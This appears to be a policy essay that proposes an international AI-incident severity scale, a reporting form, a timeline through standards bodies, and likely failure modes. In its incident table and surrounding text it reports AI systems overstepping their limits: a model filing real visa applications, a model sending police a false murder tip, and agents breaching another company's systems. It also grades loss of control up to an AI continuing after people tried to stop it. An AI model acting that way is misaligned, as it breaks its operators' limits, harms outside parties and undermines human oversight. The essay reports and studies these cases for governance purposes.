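A severity scale for AI incidents, with a reporting form, is a good candidate for a standard to carry through several groups. Allies can draft it, the United States and China need it for their alert channel, and it becomes more useful as more countries adopt it.

#### What the scale has to measure

Existing scales mostly grade harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate public reports in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. This works for counting injuries or financial losses, but many of the incidents that most worry safety researchers hurt nobody, so they would get the lowest rating.

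*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of these. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. None went any further.

The American practices of October 2026 would probably count this as a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define one as an agent breaking its operator's limits without instructions to do so, whether or not this causes damage. They exclude actions that an attacker directed. The practices also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

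As an illustration, a scale for all these cases could rate harm done, harm narrowly avoided, and loss of control. The two harm ratings each run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Loss of control is 0 if the AI system broke none of its operator's limits, 1 if it broke them but stayed inside the developer's own systems, 2 if it reached someone else's systems, and 3 if it continued after people tried to stop it.

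| Incident in 2026 | Harm done | Harm avoided | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications filed by an Anthropic model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False murder tip that another Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI agents' breach of the AI company Hugging Face | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reported false alarm about a Chinese cargo ship | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If harm were the only test, three of the four cases would get the lowest grade. The ship case shows that control should not be the only test either, because the chatbot broke no limit and still nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Governments could therefore warn each other whenever an avoided harm is rated 4 or more.

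The form also needs separate dates for when an incident happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected. Hoefer reports that in the Philadelphia case the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police were informed in early October. Most of that delay came before detection, so a reporting deadline that starts on detection would not have shortened it.

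#### Who does what, and how long it takes

The times below assume that work starts in January 2027 and that the institutes make it a priority.

| Step | Who acts | Existing practice | Still a proposal | Realistic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the scale and form | Three or four Network institutes, using cases from developers | Joint guidance | A severity scale | 7 months |
| Test it | Institutes, developers and outside researchers | Joint testing exercises | Grading the same incidents separately | 4 months |
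| Compare it with China's scale | One technical body from each country | An agreement to set up a channel | Shared levels and triggers | 6–12 months, alongside the other steps |
| Turn it into a standard | SC 42's experts draft; national bodies vote | A project on incident reports | Adding the scale to it | 18–24 months from the first draft |
| Adopt it | Governments and regulators | Citing standards in law | Citing this one | 3–12 months where reporting is already compulsory |
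| Accept one another's forms | Regulators | Mutual recognition in other fields | Recognition of AI incident reports | Another 12 months |

Seven months for a draft matches the time the Network took to produce its guidance on automated tests. Going much faster would be hard with wide consultation, as NIST took almost six months to publish the findings of its one-day workshop on AI incidents. The drafters would have existing work to build on. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, China's guidelines already have four levels of severity, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September with six reports on its models' unexpected or concerning behaviour.

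Testing the scale means checking whether different people give the same incident the same grade. Suppose two institutes each grade the harm done in 100 past incidents and agree on 70. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most incidents fall into the lowest level. If both institutes put 60% of cases in level 1, 20% in level 2, 10% in level 3 and 5% in each of the top two, they would agree on about 41.5% by chance (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this: (0.70 − 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) ≈ 0.49. The graders are only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so the drafters should rewrite the descriptions of the levels and test again.

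China would see the public material (the definitions, the levels, the blank form and a set of invented cases) and short notices about incidents that affect it, but not logs, unpatched flaws or the full investigation. Splitting the form this way also helps domestically because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes trying out safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly.

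The institutes should send SC 42 their first draft in August 2027, before the trial ends. SC 42's project on incident reports is under way and has a deadline, so a scale that arrives late might have to wait for an amendment. On this timetable, developers could use the tested scale voluntarily from December 2027. A standard would follow between February and August 2029, and the first laws could cite it between May 2029 and August 2030.

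The European Commission cited EN 18286 three months after the standard was adopted, but the Commission had requested that standard and has not requested one for general-purpose models. The exchange with China is the least predictable step, so the other groups should not make their work depend on it.

### How the arrangement can fail

#### Conflicting definitions

Different groups may use the same word for different events, as they already do with "incident". California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it. The scope varies even within Washington. Hoefer reports that a new White House task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), whereas the October practices cover only what a model does without instruction.

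An early sign of divergence is that two drafts lead to different answers for the same past case. The groups can check for this by applying every new draft to a shared file of perhaps 50 cases. If a difference is deliberate, a published table can show companies how to translate one set of categories into the other. Tanner and colleagues' participants suggested similar maps between NIST's risk framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001. They also warned that some apparent conflicts only reflect countries moving in the same direction at different speeds.

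#### Choosing the mildest forum

A company that can choose which standard to follow has reason to choose the least demanding one. OpenAI is pursuing an industry-led standard while supporting global ones, which would give it that choice but doesn't show that it is looking for the weakest standard. Mutual recognition makes the problem worse, because companies can all use the most lenient laboratory in the arrangement.

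Governments should watch for proposals that fail in one group and reappear in another, and for developers moving their tests to one country. They could require each proposal to list the other groups that have considered it. They could also accept test results only from laboratories that other members have inspected, and retest a random sample of models. A common minimum standard also helps, provided that countries may demand more. Participants in the April meeting feared that harmonising rules would otherwise lower every country's standards to those of the least strict.

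#### A first text that later entrants refuse

Microsoft's Office Open XML file format shows that a finished text presented by a small group can be voted down. The industry association Ecma approved the format in December 2006 and sent it through ISO's fast track. In September 2007 it failed both of ISO's tests for approval. Only 17 of the 32 participating members that voted (53%) were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 18 of all 69 votes (26%) were against, above the limit of a quarter. National bodies had sent in about 3,500 comments.

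After many changes, the standard passed in March 2008 with 75% of participating members in favour. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published it that November. These four countries had voted on the standard, but the fast track gave them little role in designing it.

One early sign of this problem is that commenters object to starting from the text at all, instead of asking for changes to particular clauses. Another is that many countries that will later have to use the standard abstain. The remedy is to share the draft while its main choices are still open, and to let newcomers reopen a few named points, such as the number of severity levels, without restarting the whole negotiation.

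#### Duplicated work

Office Open XML also did much the same job as OpenDocument, which was already an ISO standard, so governments and software companies had to deal with both. AI policy is becoming similarly crowded. Tanner and colleagues describe a draft report that sorts AI governance instruments into layers, from broad principles to detailed tools. According to the report, the number of layers grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. Some participants said reconciling overlapping duties is hardest for small organisations and public bodies.

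Someone should step in when two projects have nearly the same scope, or when two secretariats send the same questionnaire to the same few experts. A public register could name one lead group for each text and the date when the others will review it. The draft report calls a text that others build on an "anchor". Participants cautioned that naming too many anchors would make the label useless, so the register should allow only one incident scale.

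### One central body or many

Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings and a Brussels think tank, argue that a network of separate groups suits AI better than a central body. AI changes quickly and unpredictably, so several groups working in parallel can respond sooner, and if one stalls, the others continue. Overlapping efforts also act as experiments, since some will work and others will fail. They warn that a larger central structure could get stuck in bureaucracy and geopolitical disputes. Meta and Microsoft, which would be subject to a central regulator, are among Brookings' donors, though Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.

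Kerry and colleagues mainly compare their approach to the internet, which has no single governing body. But information can take many routes across the internet only because every network uses the same basic protocols, and one organisation, ICANN, coordinates names and addresses. The comparison therefore supports having many groups share a core text maintained by one body, which is a more centralised arrangement than it first appears. Kerry and colleagues also concede that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

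The six months of activity after ChatGPT, cited as evidence of speed, produced the White House commitments, the G7 process and the Bletchley Declaration. These were promises and principles, which are much quicker to write than a test that two laboratories can repeat.

In 2023, António Guterres and OpenAI's founders called for a central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have one definition of an incident and one address for reports, and everyone would know whom to blame if it missed something. Companies could not choose a more lenient forum. A country with two AI specialists could follow its work, but cannot send people to six groups. Kerry and colleagues cite Metcalfe's law, by which the value of a network grows roughly with the square of its connections. The number of pairs of texts that can contradict each other grows in the same way, from 10 pairs among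 five texts to 45 among ten.

For voluntary standards, distributed drafting has the better record, as the Common Criteria and the Network's guidance show. A central regulator would also need the agreement of the United States, which opposes one. But there are strong arguments for centralising a few shared functions, namely keeping the official definitions, the file of test cases and the register of projects. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a body to coordinate standards, but member states left it out of the agreement they adopted that year. An office of perhaps ten people could carry out these functions without power over developers, and the Network, SC 42 and the OECD could fund it jointly.

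Overlapping reporting systems make it more likely that someone notices an incident, but one large undeclared training run can defeat a limit on training no matter how many countries comply. A single inspectorate would make more sense for such limits than a network, if the United States and China ever agreed to admit its inspectors.
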